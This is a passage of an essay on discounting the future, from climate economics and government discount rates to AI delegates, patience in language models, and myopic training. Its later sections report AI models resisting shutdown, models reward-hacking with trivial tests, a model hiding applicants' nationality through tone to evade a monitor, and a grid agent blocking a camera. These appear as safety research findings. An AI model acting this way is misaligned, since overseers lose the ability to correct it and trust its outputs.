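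The main objection to a ρ near zero is that it would demand too much of people alive today. Suppose every dollar saved earns a return of r forever. The Ramsey formula then implies that consumption should grow at (r − ρ)/η a year, and to achieve this, society has to reinvest a share of its income equal to

(r − ρ)/(ηr)

With a return of 4% and Stern's values for ρ and η, that share is 97.5%. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta used this calculation to criticize Stern's choices, since no society saves close to that much. Nordhaus gave another example, in which climate change reduces consumption by 0.1% from 2200 onwards. On Stern's assumptions, people today should be willing to give up 56% of a year's consumption to prevent that loss.

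One reply is to raise η. With η = 2 the required saving falls to 49%, and with η = 3 to about 33%. People today then have to give up less, and later people's welfare is not treated as less important, but a higher η also raises the discount rate and so weakens the case for preventing distant damage. Allowing for technical progress also lowers the required saving, because progress makes later people richer without any saving.

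Kenneth Arrow accepted that, morally, we should be impartial between generations, but thought that people may also give some extra weight to themselves, as they do when they spend money on their own children that would do more good elsewhere. On this view, a positive ρ describes how much sacrifice we can reasonably ask of people, not how much later lives matter. This view seems worth considering, but it does not settle whether ρ should be 0.5% or 3%.

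The objection also has less force against a delegate with a fixed budget. In their *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), which advised the British government on its discount rate, the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom describe changing the rate as a zero-sum game, because departments usually receive their budgets before they choose projects. A lower rate favours a flood barrier over a road repair but takes no more money from taxpayers. A near-zero ρ is therefore much less demanding for a delegate that ranks projects than for one that decides how much a country saves.

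### Should a planner follow the market?

Nordhaus chose his ρ and η so that the resulting discount rate matched the returns people earn on investments. Part of his argument was that people reveal how they weigh the future when they save and borrow, so a planner who uses a lower rate replaces their view with a personal ethical one. He accused Stern's review of "stoking the dying embers of the British Empire".

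He also had an argument that doesn't depend on respecting people's impatience. Suppose a government can spend $100,000 now to prevent $1 million of damage in a century. If it could invest the money at 5.5% a year instead, it would have about $21 million by then, enough to compensate the victims many times over. Even someone who cares about later generations as much as our own should prefer the investment.

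This argument works only if somebody keeps the money invested for a hundred years and then gives it to the right people. The record of public savings funds is not encouraging. Venezuela's government had spent most of its fund after about five years. Money may also be unable to compensate for damage such as the loss of a species.

It is also unclear which market rate to follow. Growiec and Prettner cite a review of experiments which found that individuals discount their own future by about 33% a year on average. At that rate, a million dollars of damage in a century would be worth less than a thousandth of a cent today. Economists typically use about 5% in models of whole economies. Drupp and colleagues report that since 1900 government bonds have returned about 1.8% a year after inflation, and short-term government bills about 0.8%.

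Some of these differences have good explanations. Shares return more than bonds partly because they are riskier, and experiments may measure present bias as well as steady impatience. But a planner has to decide which of these influences to keep, and that takes a judgement about values as well as data. Market prices are also set mostly by people saving for their own lifetimes. People who will live in 2126 can't trade yet, so their interests affect prices only as far as people alive now care about them.

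### What experts recommend

Drupp and colleagues surveyed 627 economists who had published on discounting, asking what rate an international organisation should use for public projects that affect later generations. In 2014, 185 replied with figures. Their recommendations ranged from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. More than three quarters found 2% acceptable, and 92% were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%.

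They agreed much less about the reasons. The most common choice for ρ was zero, but the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1%, and the highest was 8%. Only 38% chose 0.1% or less, although the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had just reported a broad consensus for a rate at or near zero. Most respondents did not simply apply the Ramsey formula. Putting each expert's own ρ, η and g into it gives an average of about 3.5%, but the average rate they recommended was 2.3%. Many said they also considered uncertainty or the growing scarcity of natural goods.

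About 80% of the experts thought that both ethics and market returns should influence the rate, and on average they gave ethics somewhat more weight. Experts who relied entirely on market returns would be expected to recommend a rate 2 percentage points higher than those who relied entirely on ethics.

Agreement on 2% is useful to a government that needs one number now, but a delegate would also need to know how to adjust the rate if growth changes. Suppose that growth is 2%. One expert reaches a discount rate of 2% with ρ = 0 and η = 1, and another reaches it with ρ = 1% and η = 0.5. If growth then stops, the first expert's rate falls to 0% and the second's to 1%. The first would value $1 million of damage a century from now at $1 million today, and the second would value it at about $370,000.

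Philosophers may offer other reasons for choosing a discount rate. Nesje, Freeman and colleagues surveyed philosophers and economists and concluded that more inclusive and deliberative methods can build support for climate policy across disciplines. Such support would make a rate easier to accept, but would not show that those who still disagree are mistaken.

### What governments use

In Britain, HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* sets the rate at 3.5% for short-term proposals, made up of 0.5% for ρ, 2% for growth with η = 1, and 1% for catastrophic risk. The rate falls to 3.0% for years 31 to 75 and to 2.5% after that. In June 2026, Freeman and Groom recommended starting at 3%, mainly because they expect growth of only 1.5%. They kept ρ at 0.5%, but noted that some approaches to welfare require it to be zero and that good evidence on society's preferences is scarce.

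Their review also shows how far the two sides in the climate dispute have converged. They estimated a risk-free rate of about 1.9% from the Ramsey formula, with an allowance for rare economic disasters, and about 2% from the yield on inflation-protected British government bonds. They settled on 2% and added 1% for the risk of a typical project. The agreement is partly luck, because bond yields move with the market and were far below the official rate a few years ago.

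The United States has changed its discount rates twice since 2023. Under guidance from 2003, agencies were to use both 3%, based on the return to savers, and 7%, based on the return to private investment. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced these with a default of 2%, which fell gradually to 1.1% for distant effects, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) explain in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* that the 2% figure came from thirty years of government bond yields, and that the final version dropped the Ramsey formula as an alternative. The new rate implied more patience, but it was still based on market returns.

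On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance in the executive order *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025). That April, the White House budget office (OMB) also brought back its 1992 guidance for federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025). The Environmental Protection Agency has since told its staff to use the older rates when they estimate the health benefits of cleaner air, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*.

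The table applies several of these rates to the same million dollars of damage in a hundred years.

| Source of the rate | Yearly rate | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert, 2014 | 2% | $138,000 |
| Freeman and Groom's proposal for Britain, 2026 | 3%, falling to 2.25% | $78,000 |
| US guidance of 2003, lower rate | 3% | $52,000 |
| Current British guidance | 3.5%, falling to 2.5% | $51,000 |
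| US guidance of 2003, higher rate | 7% | $1,150 |
| Britain in 1969 | 10% | $73 |

The 2003 guidance also lets American agencies show results at a lower rate when a policy affects later generations. Even so, the official value of distant damage fell sharply after the 2024 election, without any new evidence about the future. The order's stated purpose was to reduce the burden of regulation, and a higher discount rate supports that aim because many regulations impose costs now and bring benefits later. The earlier cut in the rate had the opposite effect. A delegate that follows official guidance would inherit these reversals.

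### Combining people who disagree

A government might try to avoid choosing between its citizens by combining their discount rates. As the discussion of public saving showed, averaging their preferences makes a government behave as if it were present-biased, even if every citizen is time-consistent. Jackson and Yariv (2011) illustrate this in *Collective Dynamic Choice* with two people who share everything they receive, one with δ = 0.5 and the other with δ = 0.8.

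An impatient person and a patient one, who discount well-being by factors of 0.5 and 0.8 per day, make a joint choice by adding their discounted values. They can each have 10 units of well-being today or 15 tomorrow. Taking the 10 is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the pair, and waiting is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further away, the 10 is worth 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 and the 15 is worth 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But the next day they face the original choice and take the 10 instead. Alone, the impatient person would always take the 10 and the patient one would always wait.

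The pair change their minds because the impatient person cares so little about distant outcomes that the patient person's preference determines the choice. As the outcomes get closer, the impatient person cares more about them and so has more influence.

A delegate with a fixed compromise rate would be consistent, but it would sometimes reject a plan that everyone wants. Suppose it uses δ = 0.65, halfway between the two. A project gives each person 41 units now, takes 130 from them next period, and gives them 100 the period after.

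- At δ = 0.5, the project is worth 41 − 65 + 25 = 1.
- At δ = 0.8, it is worth 41 − 104 + 64 = 1.
- At δ = 0.65, it is worth 41 − 84.5 + 42.25 = −1.25.

The delegate turns down the project that both people want. Jackson and Yariv prove that this is unavoidable when people discount at different rates. Any method of combining their preferences that respects unanimous wishes must be time-inconsistent, unless it follows one person. Majority voting doesn't help, because it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When they asked people in a laboratory to make such choices for others, three quarters showed a present bias and fewer than 2% were consistent.

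### Two ways to live with the result

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman treated disagreement about the discount rate as uncertainty about which rate is right. He argued for averaging the values that each rate gives, instead of averaging the rates. If 1% and 5% are equally likely, a million dollars in a century is worth about $370,000 today at the first rate and $7,600 at the second. The average is $189,000, equivalent to a constant rate of about 1.7%. Using the average rate of 3% would give only $52,000. The further away the outcome, the closer the combined rate comes to the lowest one, because the values at higher rates become too small to add much to the average.

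In 2001 Weitzman applied this reasoning to the answers of more than 2,000 economists, whose preferred discount rates ranged from −3% to 27%. His resulting schedule started at 4% and fell to zero after 300 years. Britain's declining discount rates have a similar basis.

Whether falling rates lead to broken plans depends on why they fall. If there is one right rate that we don't yet know, we may learn it over time, and changing a plan because of new information is not inconsistent. But if people disagree about values, there may be nothing to learn. Under the British schedule, a project that costs £100 in year 40 and brings in £103.20 a year later passes the test today, because the rate for that period is 3%. If the government still uses the same schedule in forty years, the rate for that same period will be 3.5% and the project will fail.

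Millner and Heal reply to Jackson and Yariv more directly in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*. They argue that a group can be consistent if it drops the requirement to judge the future the same way whatever the date. In the example, the pair would keep using the weights from the first day, so on the second day they would still compare 13 with 13.35 and wait as planned.

This avoids broken plans, but the patient person gains influence as time passes. After ten days, the patient person's wishes would count about 110 times as much as the other's. The starting date also matters a lot, and it is hard to see why people in 2076 should accept weights that their grandparents fixed in 2026. Millner and Heal conclude that people's observed choices cannot settle whether a group should keep its original weights or start afresh each time. For a delegate, the choice is between binding later principals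 and letting them reverse its plans.

Millner later suggested a partial solution. If planners accept that they might come to hold other ethical views and give those views some weight, they will all agree on the discount rate for the very distant future, even though they disagree about nearer dates. That result is attractive, but it would not persuade a planner who is certain of being right.

### What the principal has to decide

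These difficulties matter less when a delegate serves one person and the consequences affect only that person. An AI system with a million users could follow each user's own plan without having to combine their discount rates. The problem arises when one decision binds many people, such as how a city invests its reserves, or affects people who have no say in it.

In those cases, telling a delegate to be patient does not fully specify how it should discount. Somebody has to choose ρ and η, say whose growth forecasts to use, and decide whether the weights start afresh each year. Experts can forecast growth better than most people, and they can show what a choice implies, as Dasgupta did when he calculated how much people would have to save. But knowing more about discounting does not give an economist special authority on how much a stranger's welfare in 2126 should count. Who may make that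 choice is a separate question, about legitimacy. If nobody makes it deliberately, an AI delegate's training will determine how it weighs later outcomes.

The delegate could leave ρ out of its calculations. For projects that affect later generations, Freeman and Groom recommend publishing the costs and benefits for each period without discounting, so that people can discuss fairness separately. A delegate could present its advice this way and let the principal decide how to weigh the generations. This would suit a government considering a nuclear waste store, but not a system that makes thousands of small investment decisions a day, because nobody could review them all.

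## Can an AI system be made more patient than its users?

Some AI systems plan by adding up the rewards they expect at each future step, and a programmer sets their patience with one number. This number is the discount factor δ, which machine-learning papers write as γ. At γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away keeps about 0.5% of its value, and at γ = 0.99 it keeps about 60%. Making such a system more patient than its user is therefore easy, but working out what the user would want without present bias is much harder, because the evidence comes from someone who has that bias. Most AI assistants, however, are language models, which have no such number to set.

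### Learning from a user who gives in

A system can infer what its user values from what the user does, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest versions assume that people do what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. They would therefore infer that someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit wants to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) avoids this error by estimating a person's preferences together with how they discount the future.

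In one example from Evans and colleagues, a simulated walker goes out to eat three times and chooses a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. Under a model without temptation, the inference is that the walker prefers doughnuts and that the café visit was a slip. Their model gives a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, since someone with that preference could still give in when passing the doughnut shop. People reason similarly. When 120 people saw someone who had favoured the café but stopped for doughnuts on the way there, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation.

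However, the model reaches this answer only because its designers built in an account of how temptation works. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that any behaviour is compatible with any set of values, given a suitable account of how the person reasons. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because a person who pursues one set of goals badly is about as simple to describe as one who pursues the opposite goals in the opposite way. The designers have to add an assumption that the data can't supply, such as that plans made a day ahead show what people really want. Strotz made a similar judgement about distant choices, which observation alone can't confirm.

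Even a system that knew exactly how its user discounts could make mistakes. Suppose two users, both with β = 0.5 and δ = 1, can sign up today to exercise tomorrow. The first is the person from the earlier example. The second dislikes exercise less, gains less from it, and gets 1.5 units of satisfaction just from signing up.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction from signing up | 0 | 1.5 |
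| Effort of exercising | 6 | 3 |
| Later benefit | 8 | 2 |
| Value of signing up, judged today | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, judged on the day | −2 | −2 |
| Value of exercising to a delegate with β = 1 | 2 | −1 |

Both users sign up and then stay at home, and their preferences are equally strong at each point. But a patient delegate should take the first to the gym and leave the second alone. Some of the gym members in Carrera and colleagues' experiment may have been like the second user, accepting contracts because they felt they ought to.

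*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that this problem arises in nearly all tasks that end within a limited number of steps. If the system discounts the next step differently from the user, it can't learn enough about the user's values from the user's behaviour alone to determine what it should do. This is true even if the system watches the user for an unlimited time.

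### Keeping the user's values as they are today

A system could instead adopt the user's values at one moment and keep them. Armstrong (2017), in *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, imagines a person with long-term goals and short-term pleasures, who discounts the pleasures much faster. If each day of delay takes 1% off the value of a goal and 20% off the value of a pleasure, a goal twenty days away keeps about 82% of its value and a pleasure about 1%. The person never notices, because they measure delay from the current day, so today's pleasures always count in full. A system that kept discounting from the first day would soon ignore pleasures almost completely.

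Discounting both at the slower rate would make the person consistent too, but it would give future pleasures far more weight in long-term plans than they have now. Armstrong also considers looking at how the person actually lives and choosing consistent values that would produce about the same share of indulgence, or slightly less. This seems closest to what most people would want from an assistant, but somebody has to decide which indulgences are part of a good life and which are lapses.

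Vanessa Kosoy replied that keeping today's values is correct by definition, since a person designing an agent now will give the highest rating to one that shares their current values. That is true of the person's choice at that moment, but it doesn't show that they should still be bound by it a year later. A user who set up the system on a different day might also have given it different values.

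How much harm this does depends on how people discount. In the β-δ model, keeping today's values only removes present bias, because every later date has the same β. With other discount functions, the system's preferences diverge from its user's over time. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) uses the function 1/(1 + t), where t is the delay in days. On Monday, 16 units on Tuesday are worth 8 and 30 units on Wednesday are worth 10, so the person plans to wait. On Tuesday, they are worth 16 and 15, so the person takes the 16. A system that kept Monday's weights would still compare 8 with 10 and wait.

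But such a system also becomes more patient as it ages. On its first day, delaying an immediate reward by a day halves its value, but after 99 days the same delay reduces it by only about 1%. The user's discounting restarts every day, so the user stays as impatient as ever. Miller and Yampolskiy also warn that an AI system which inherited human discounting would be time-inconsistent and might try to restrict its own later choices, even by limiting what it could later know. They urge designers to choose time-consistent preferences from the start.

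### Advising without deciding

A mistake about the user's values does less damage if the system only gives advice. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) discusses AI systems run by companies with fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care that a doctor owes a patient or a trustee owes a beneficiary. The paper suggests that such a system could correct its principal's inconsistencies, much as a financial adviser encourages a client to think about retirement. The system could learn what the client values by assuming one level of patience, then make recommendations as if the client were more patient.

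Skalse and Abate's later result shows why the first step is unreliable if the system learns only from behaviour. The second step has a different problem. Benthall and Shekman use a formula with a constant discount factor, written δ here. Raising δ makes the advice more patient than the client's own plans, whereas correcting present bias only requires setting β to 1.

Benthall and Shekman recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including direct questions and measures of well-being, though they note that people's answers change with the wording. The law can also settle some matters in advance. American trustees, for instance, have to invest according to modern portfolio theory, so they don't need to infer each client's attitude to risk from behaviour. Such a standard is predictable, but it treats clients with different values alike.

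Advice, like a reminder, does little for a user who agrees with it but is tempted anyway. It works better when it leads to an arrangement made in advance, such as an automatic transfer into savings. How firmly the system should then keep to the arrangement depends on what loyalty means, and legal views differ on whether a fiduciary must follow the principal's instructions or serve their best interests. Benthall and Shekman give the example of an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a short time in case the user deleted them by accident. A savings assistant could treat a sudden withdrawal the same way.

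### How patient are language models?

Language models learn from human writing, so they might pick up human impatience. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offers some support for this. It describes an experiment in which models chose between $1,000 now and a larger sum 1 to 60 months later. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbolic curve, the pattern economists find in people, in which a reward's value falls steeply over short delays and more slowly over long ones. More capable models followed the curve more closely. A model that acted on such a curve would be time-inconsistent.

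Later studies found less orderly discounting. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) gave models choices between smaller, sooner payments and larger, later ones, varying the delay and the extra amount for waiting. Most models' choices did not fit orderly discounting. Qwen3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, needed less compensation for longer delays, as if waiting were a benefit. The larger Qwen3-8B behaved as expected, although it hardly discounted payments after short delays.

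*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people on a standard questionnaire of 27 money choices. By its figures, $100 in a hundred days is worth about $43 today to a typical person and between $70 and $86 to the models. But when the models wrote out their reasoning first, the 4B model became more present-biased and the 8B model more patient. If a model's patience depends on whether it writes out its reasoning, a developer can't assume that the model will be equally patient in another task.

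A model's preference for later money may not reflect patience, because a model that ignores deadlines will also look very patient on a questionnaire. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered a 4B model $20,000 in six months or at least $100,000 in ten years, and told it that the money had to arrive within a deadline of one to five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet the model chose the larger one about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Of the 29 other models they tested, only some of the leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time.

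### Telling a model to be patient

The simplest way to change a model's time preference is to instruct it. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) told 12 models to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. They then offered each model a choice between 20 cents in four weeks and a sum in one week that fell from 20 to 13 cents over eight questions. The sum at which a model switched to the later payment gave its discount factor for the three-week gap. The discount factors under the two instructions could differ by at most 0.33.

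Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both reason before answering, came close to that difference. Some models gave the same answer every time, some gave scattered answers, and GPT-4o became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The two responsive models also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told they were living through a disaster. Telling a model which country it lived in had no clear effect.

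Both payments in the test are in the future, so β affects them equally and cancels out, and a model with a severe present bias could appear perfectly patient. A model also gets the highest possible score if it prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week, but with constant discounting, anyone who values a benefit a year away at more than about 41% of its full value would make the same choice. A mildly impatient system and one that cares about the next century would therefore get the same score.

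Mazyaki and colleagues also asked the models to explain their answers. DeepSeek's model wrote that it had no use for money and had based its answer on how people commonly decide. The experiment may therefore measure how well a model can imitate a patient or impatient person. That ability is useful in an assistant meant to adapt to its user's stated plan, but it also means that another instruction could undo the patience.

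### Changing the model from inside

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tried to alter a model's time preference without changing its instructions. They worked with one version of Qwen3-4B and first looked for the parts that affected its choices. For example, they copied internal activity from a run with one deadline into a run with another and checked whether the answer changed. Several methods pointed to the model's middle and later layers.

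They then added a fixed pattern to the activity in some of those layers while the model answered. At a high setting, this multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, and reversing the pattern made short-term answers more likely. In open-ended answers, the model moved between dealing with immediate problems and planning strategically. At a slightly higher setting, its writing got worse.

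The effect is real, but it is far from enough to let developers set a specific discount rate. A developer who wanted β = 1 and δ = 0.97 would not know how strong to make the added pattern, or whether the result would hold for a delay of ten years as well as ten days. The researchers tested only one small model and one kind of financial choice. They suggest that developers could also monitor this internal activity and intervene if it drifted, which may be more useful than trying to set a model's patience in advance.

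### Saying and waiting

A model can choose a delayed payment on a questionnaire with one answer, but a patient agent has to keep turning down the immediate reward. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026) tested whether agents would keep waiting in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*. They used a version of the marshmallow experiment, in which children could eat one sweet now or wait for two. In 19,200 runs, agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite decided at each simulated minute whether to eat or wait. An agent scored 1 point for eating at any time and 2 for waiting until the end, which took about twenty simulated minutes.

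About 76% of the agents waited to the end, and half of the rest ate at the first opportunity. The assigned character mattered most. Agents told to act as children had 66 times the odds of eating in any given minute compared with those told to act as adults. Nearly all agents assigned neither an age nor a craving for sweets waited. Requiring agents to question themselves before each decision raised the odds of eating by 42%, although Manakina and colleagues had expected it to help them wait. An assistant that closely imitates its user may therefore copy the user's impatience, and making it reflect more often won't necessarily correct this.

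Even here, waiting was no burden for the agents, because the program simply told them that a minute had passed. None of these studies followed an agent through hours of real work, where patience might mean writing tests that will save trouble next month instead of taking a shortcut that looks finished today. An agent could choose the larger, later sum every time on a questionnaire and still take the shortcut. A better test would give agents long tasks in which careful early work helps only later, and measure how much of that work they do.

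The length of task that a system can complete does not show how patient it is. A coding agent may work for a whole day and give no weight to anything that happens after the user accepts its work, while a pension calculator that finishes in a second can give weight to benefits forty years away.

### When the delegate plans for a different period

A system can also serve its principal badly by planning too few steps ahead, even if it gives every step equal weight. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem mathematically. In its main example, an AI assistant has three ways of responding and tries to maximise a user's total satisfaction over a conversation. The user leaves if the running total falls to zero.

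| Response | Effect on satisfaction | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | Always +1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 |
| Very detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 |

Suppose the total is 10 and the assistant plans only one reply ahead. Any bad outcome ends the conversation, so the assistant counts a loss of at most 10. It therefore values the moderate answer at 8 and the very detailed one at 9. It gives the very detailed answer, which has a 5% chance of doing ten times the harm it counted.

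The best choice changes if the assistant plans much further ahead. With 200 replies to come, each worth about 7 points, a 5% chance of losing the user means an expected loss of about 70 points. Asking for more detail eleven times would bring the total above 20, where one bad moderate answer no longer ends the conversation. Each request gives up about 6 points, or 66 in all, so caution is now slightly better. Jarne Ornia and colleagues find that the assistant stops choosing the risky answer when its horizon is somewhere between 100 and 200 replies. A principal who cares about the long run may therefore get a reckless delegate simply because the delegate's horizon is short.

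Harsher penalties don't solve this. If the worst outcome counted as −1,000 instead of −100, the assistant with a total of 10 would still treat it as −10. The principal has to make the safe response more attractive or lengthen the horizon. These results assume the assistant knows all the probabilities and plans perfectly, which real assistants don't. But the problem is familiar from companies whose managers gamble when bankruptcy is near.

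An agent with a longer horizon than its principal makes the opposite mistake. If the user needs only one good answer, the moderate answer is best, worth 7 on average. An assistant planning for 200 replies would instead ask for more detail, which is worth 1 to the user, because it favours replies that keep the conversation going.

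## Are AI systems with long horizons less safe?

An AI agent that gives weight to distant outcomes has more reason to prepare for them, and some useful preparations are dangerous. It might collect money, computing power or access that nobody meant it to have, or try to stop people from switching it off. An agent that gives weight only to the immediate reward from its next action has no reason to do these things for the sake of a later reward. Some safety researchers have therefore proposed myopic training, which aims to keep outcomes beyond a short horizon from shaping a system's behaviour.

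### When preparation pays

Two agents with the same goal can differ in whether they gather resources solely because one is more patient. Suppose an agent can either earn 1 unit per step for ever, or earn nothing for 10 steps while it gathers resources and then earn 2 units per step for ever. With a discount factor of δ, the first option is worth 1/(1 − δ) and the second is worth 2δ¹⁰/(1 − δ). The agent therefore gathers resources only if δ¹⁰ exceeds ½, which requires δ to be above about 0.933. At δ = 0.9, gathering is worth about 7 and not gathering is worth 10. At δ = 0.99, gathering is worth about 181 and not gathering is worth 100.

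A short planning horizon works much like impatience, although the two are not the same. An agent that gives full weight to the next n steps and none to later ones compares n with 2(n − 10), so it gathers resources only if n is greater than 20.

A much less patient agent would still resist shutdown. Suppose its operators will switch it off after the current step. It can earn 1 now, or spend the step disabling the switch and earn 1 in every later step. Disabling the switch is worth δ/(1 − δ), which exceeds 1 whenever δ is above 0.5. If disabling the switch reduces that step's earnings by only a tenth, any δ above about 0.09 is enough. An agent given δ = 0.9 to discourage resource gathering would therefore still have a strong reason to stay on. Extreme myopia would remove that reason, but it can also make an agent reckless, like the assistant that planned only one reply ahead.

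### Theorems about power and shutdown

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to show that agents with most goals would seek power, an argument Thorstad (2026) explains in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. They defined an agent's power in a situation as roughly how well it could expect to do from there, averaged over the goals it might have. They proved that situations with more options give an agent more power for most goals, and that it is usually best to keep options open. "Most" here means that if you take any assignment of rewards to situations and shuffle it in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour having more options as favour having fewer.

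For example, an agent can either shut down forever or enter a room with two places, where it can stay in either place indefinitely. The three outcomes have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The agent cares only about the long run, so it chooses the outcome with reward 3. That outcome is shutdown in two of the six possible orders and a place in the room in the other four. If the room had 99 places and all 100 outcomes had different rewards, shutdown would be best in 1% of the orders.

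Turner and colleagues' basic theorems hold for any discount factor below 1, so they cover impatient agents as well as patient ones. Their conclusion about shutdown, however, concerns agents that maximise average reward over time, which amounts to not discounting at all. They also conjectured that agents with a discount factor close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

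Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended this work to trained agents in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). In their model, shutting down brings a reward once, while an agent that stays on can collect a reward repeatedly by returning to the same place. If shutting down is best under some set of rewards, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for such a place will make a patient enough agent prefer to stay on. The farther away the place is, the more patient the agent must be. If the place is five steps away and the agent can then stay there, its repeated reward outweighs a single reward of the same size now only if the discount factor δ is above about 0.755.

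Predicting behaviour from these theorems requires an assumption about which goals agents will have. Thorstad objects that training doesn't assign goals at random. Someone who helps an old lady across the street didn't avoid robbing her by luck, even though there are many more ways to harm her than to help. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep. By Turner and colleagues' reasoning, most agents would then choose to go there. Unless this easy change would solve the problem, counting options is a poor guide to behaviour.

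Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any set of rewards that fits its training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thorstad replies that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. He adds that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would do harm, so an agent that cares somewhat about people has a reason to comply.

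Thorstad also discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining more clearly how to comply. This kind of resistance doesn't require a long horizon, since the models had only a list of problems to finish.

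Thorstad is right that counting possible goals doesn't show how likely an agent is to have them. But he mainly argues against the claim that AI agents would cause an existential catastrophe, and a delegate can also cause much less severe harm, for instance by keeping access to a bank account after its user wants it back. The resource-gathering example seems a better reason for caution than the theorems, because it doesn't depend on shuffled goals. It takes one ordinary goal and changes only δ.

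### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

A fully myopic agent is not much help with long-term plans. *MONA*, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), proposes training the agent on near outcomes only and leaving foresight to an overseer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that come after it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and for the overseer's rating of how useful it will be later. The overseer gives this rating without seeing how the action turns out. The method is equivalent to setting δ to zero and adding the overseer's forecast to the reward.

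Such an agent can act patiently, but only because of its overseer's rating. In the example of the hour of exercise, an agent with δ = 0 and no overseer would count only the effort of 6 and skip the session. If an overseer with no present bias adds 8 for the later benefit, exercising scores 2 and the agent chooses it.

MONA aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent uses an early action to set up a later one and gets a high score in a way its designers wouldn't want. Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An evaluator checks whether the tests are correct, but not whether they are thorough, so trivial and thorough tests both score 0.9. The program then passes all of the trivial tests, scoring 1, but only 60% of the thorough ones, scoring 0.6. Ordinary training adds the two scores, so it rewards the agent more for writing trivial tests (1.9)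 than thorough ones (1.5). MONA rewards the test-writing step based only on the evaluator's 0.9, so it doesn't favor trivial tests.

Farquhar and colleagues ran this experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that made its programs look good, but the programs did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, it got a lower measured score but wrote better programs. Both methods used the same rewards, and the researchers ran each ten times.

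In another experiment, the same model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant, and the monitor missed this. The MONA model scored about as well as a model could without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality did not change its decisions.

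The last experiment varied the horizon directly. In a grid game, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole, where a camera would detect it and end the game. An agent that blocked the camera could push in a second box and score twice. Agents with a long enough horizon learned to block the camera, while a fully myopic agent with accurate approval ratings pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers made the ratings less accurate, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but a moderate horizon could still give good performance without cheating.

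### What MONA doesn't guarantee

MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as flattering a user or writing a program that just lists the expected answers. If developers let a single step cover too much work, the agent could carry out a whole scheme within it. The agent still gains from persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Farquhar and colleagues stress that MONA removes a reason to learn multi-step hacks but doesn't guarantee that a model won't attempt them, since the model may have picked up such tendencies elsewhere in its training.

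The overseer's ratings also must not depend on what happens after the model acts. In a variation on the loan experiment, the researchers based the ratings on the decisions of a separate, unchanging copy of the model. The model in training learned to influence that copy through its tone, and nationality again affected the decisions. This requirement makes MONA awkward for long-term tasks, where people would normally use results to learn which early steps were worth taking.

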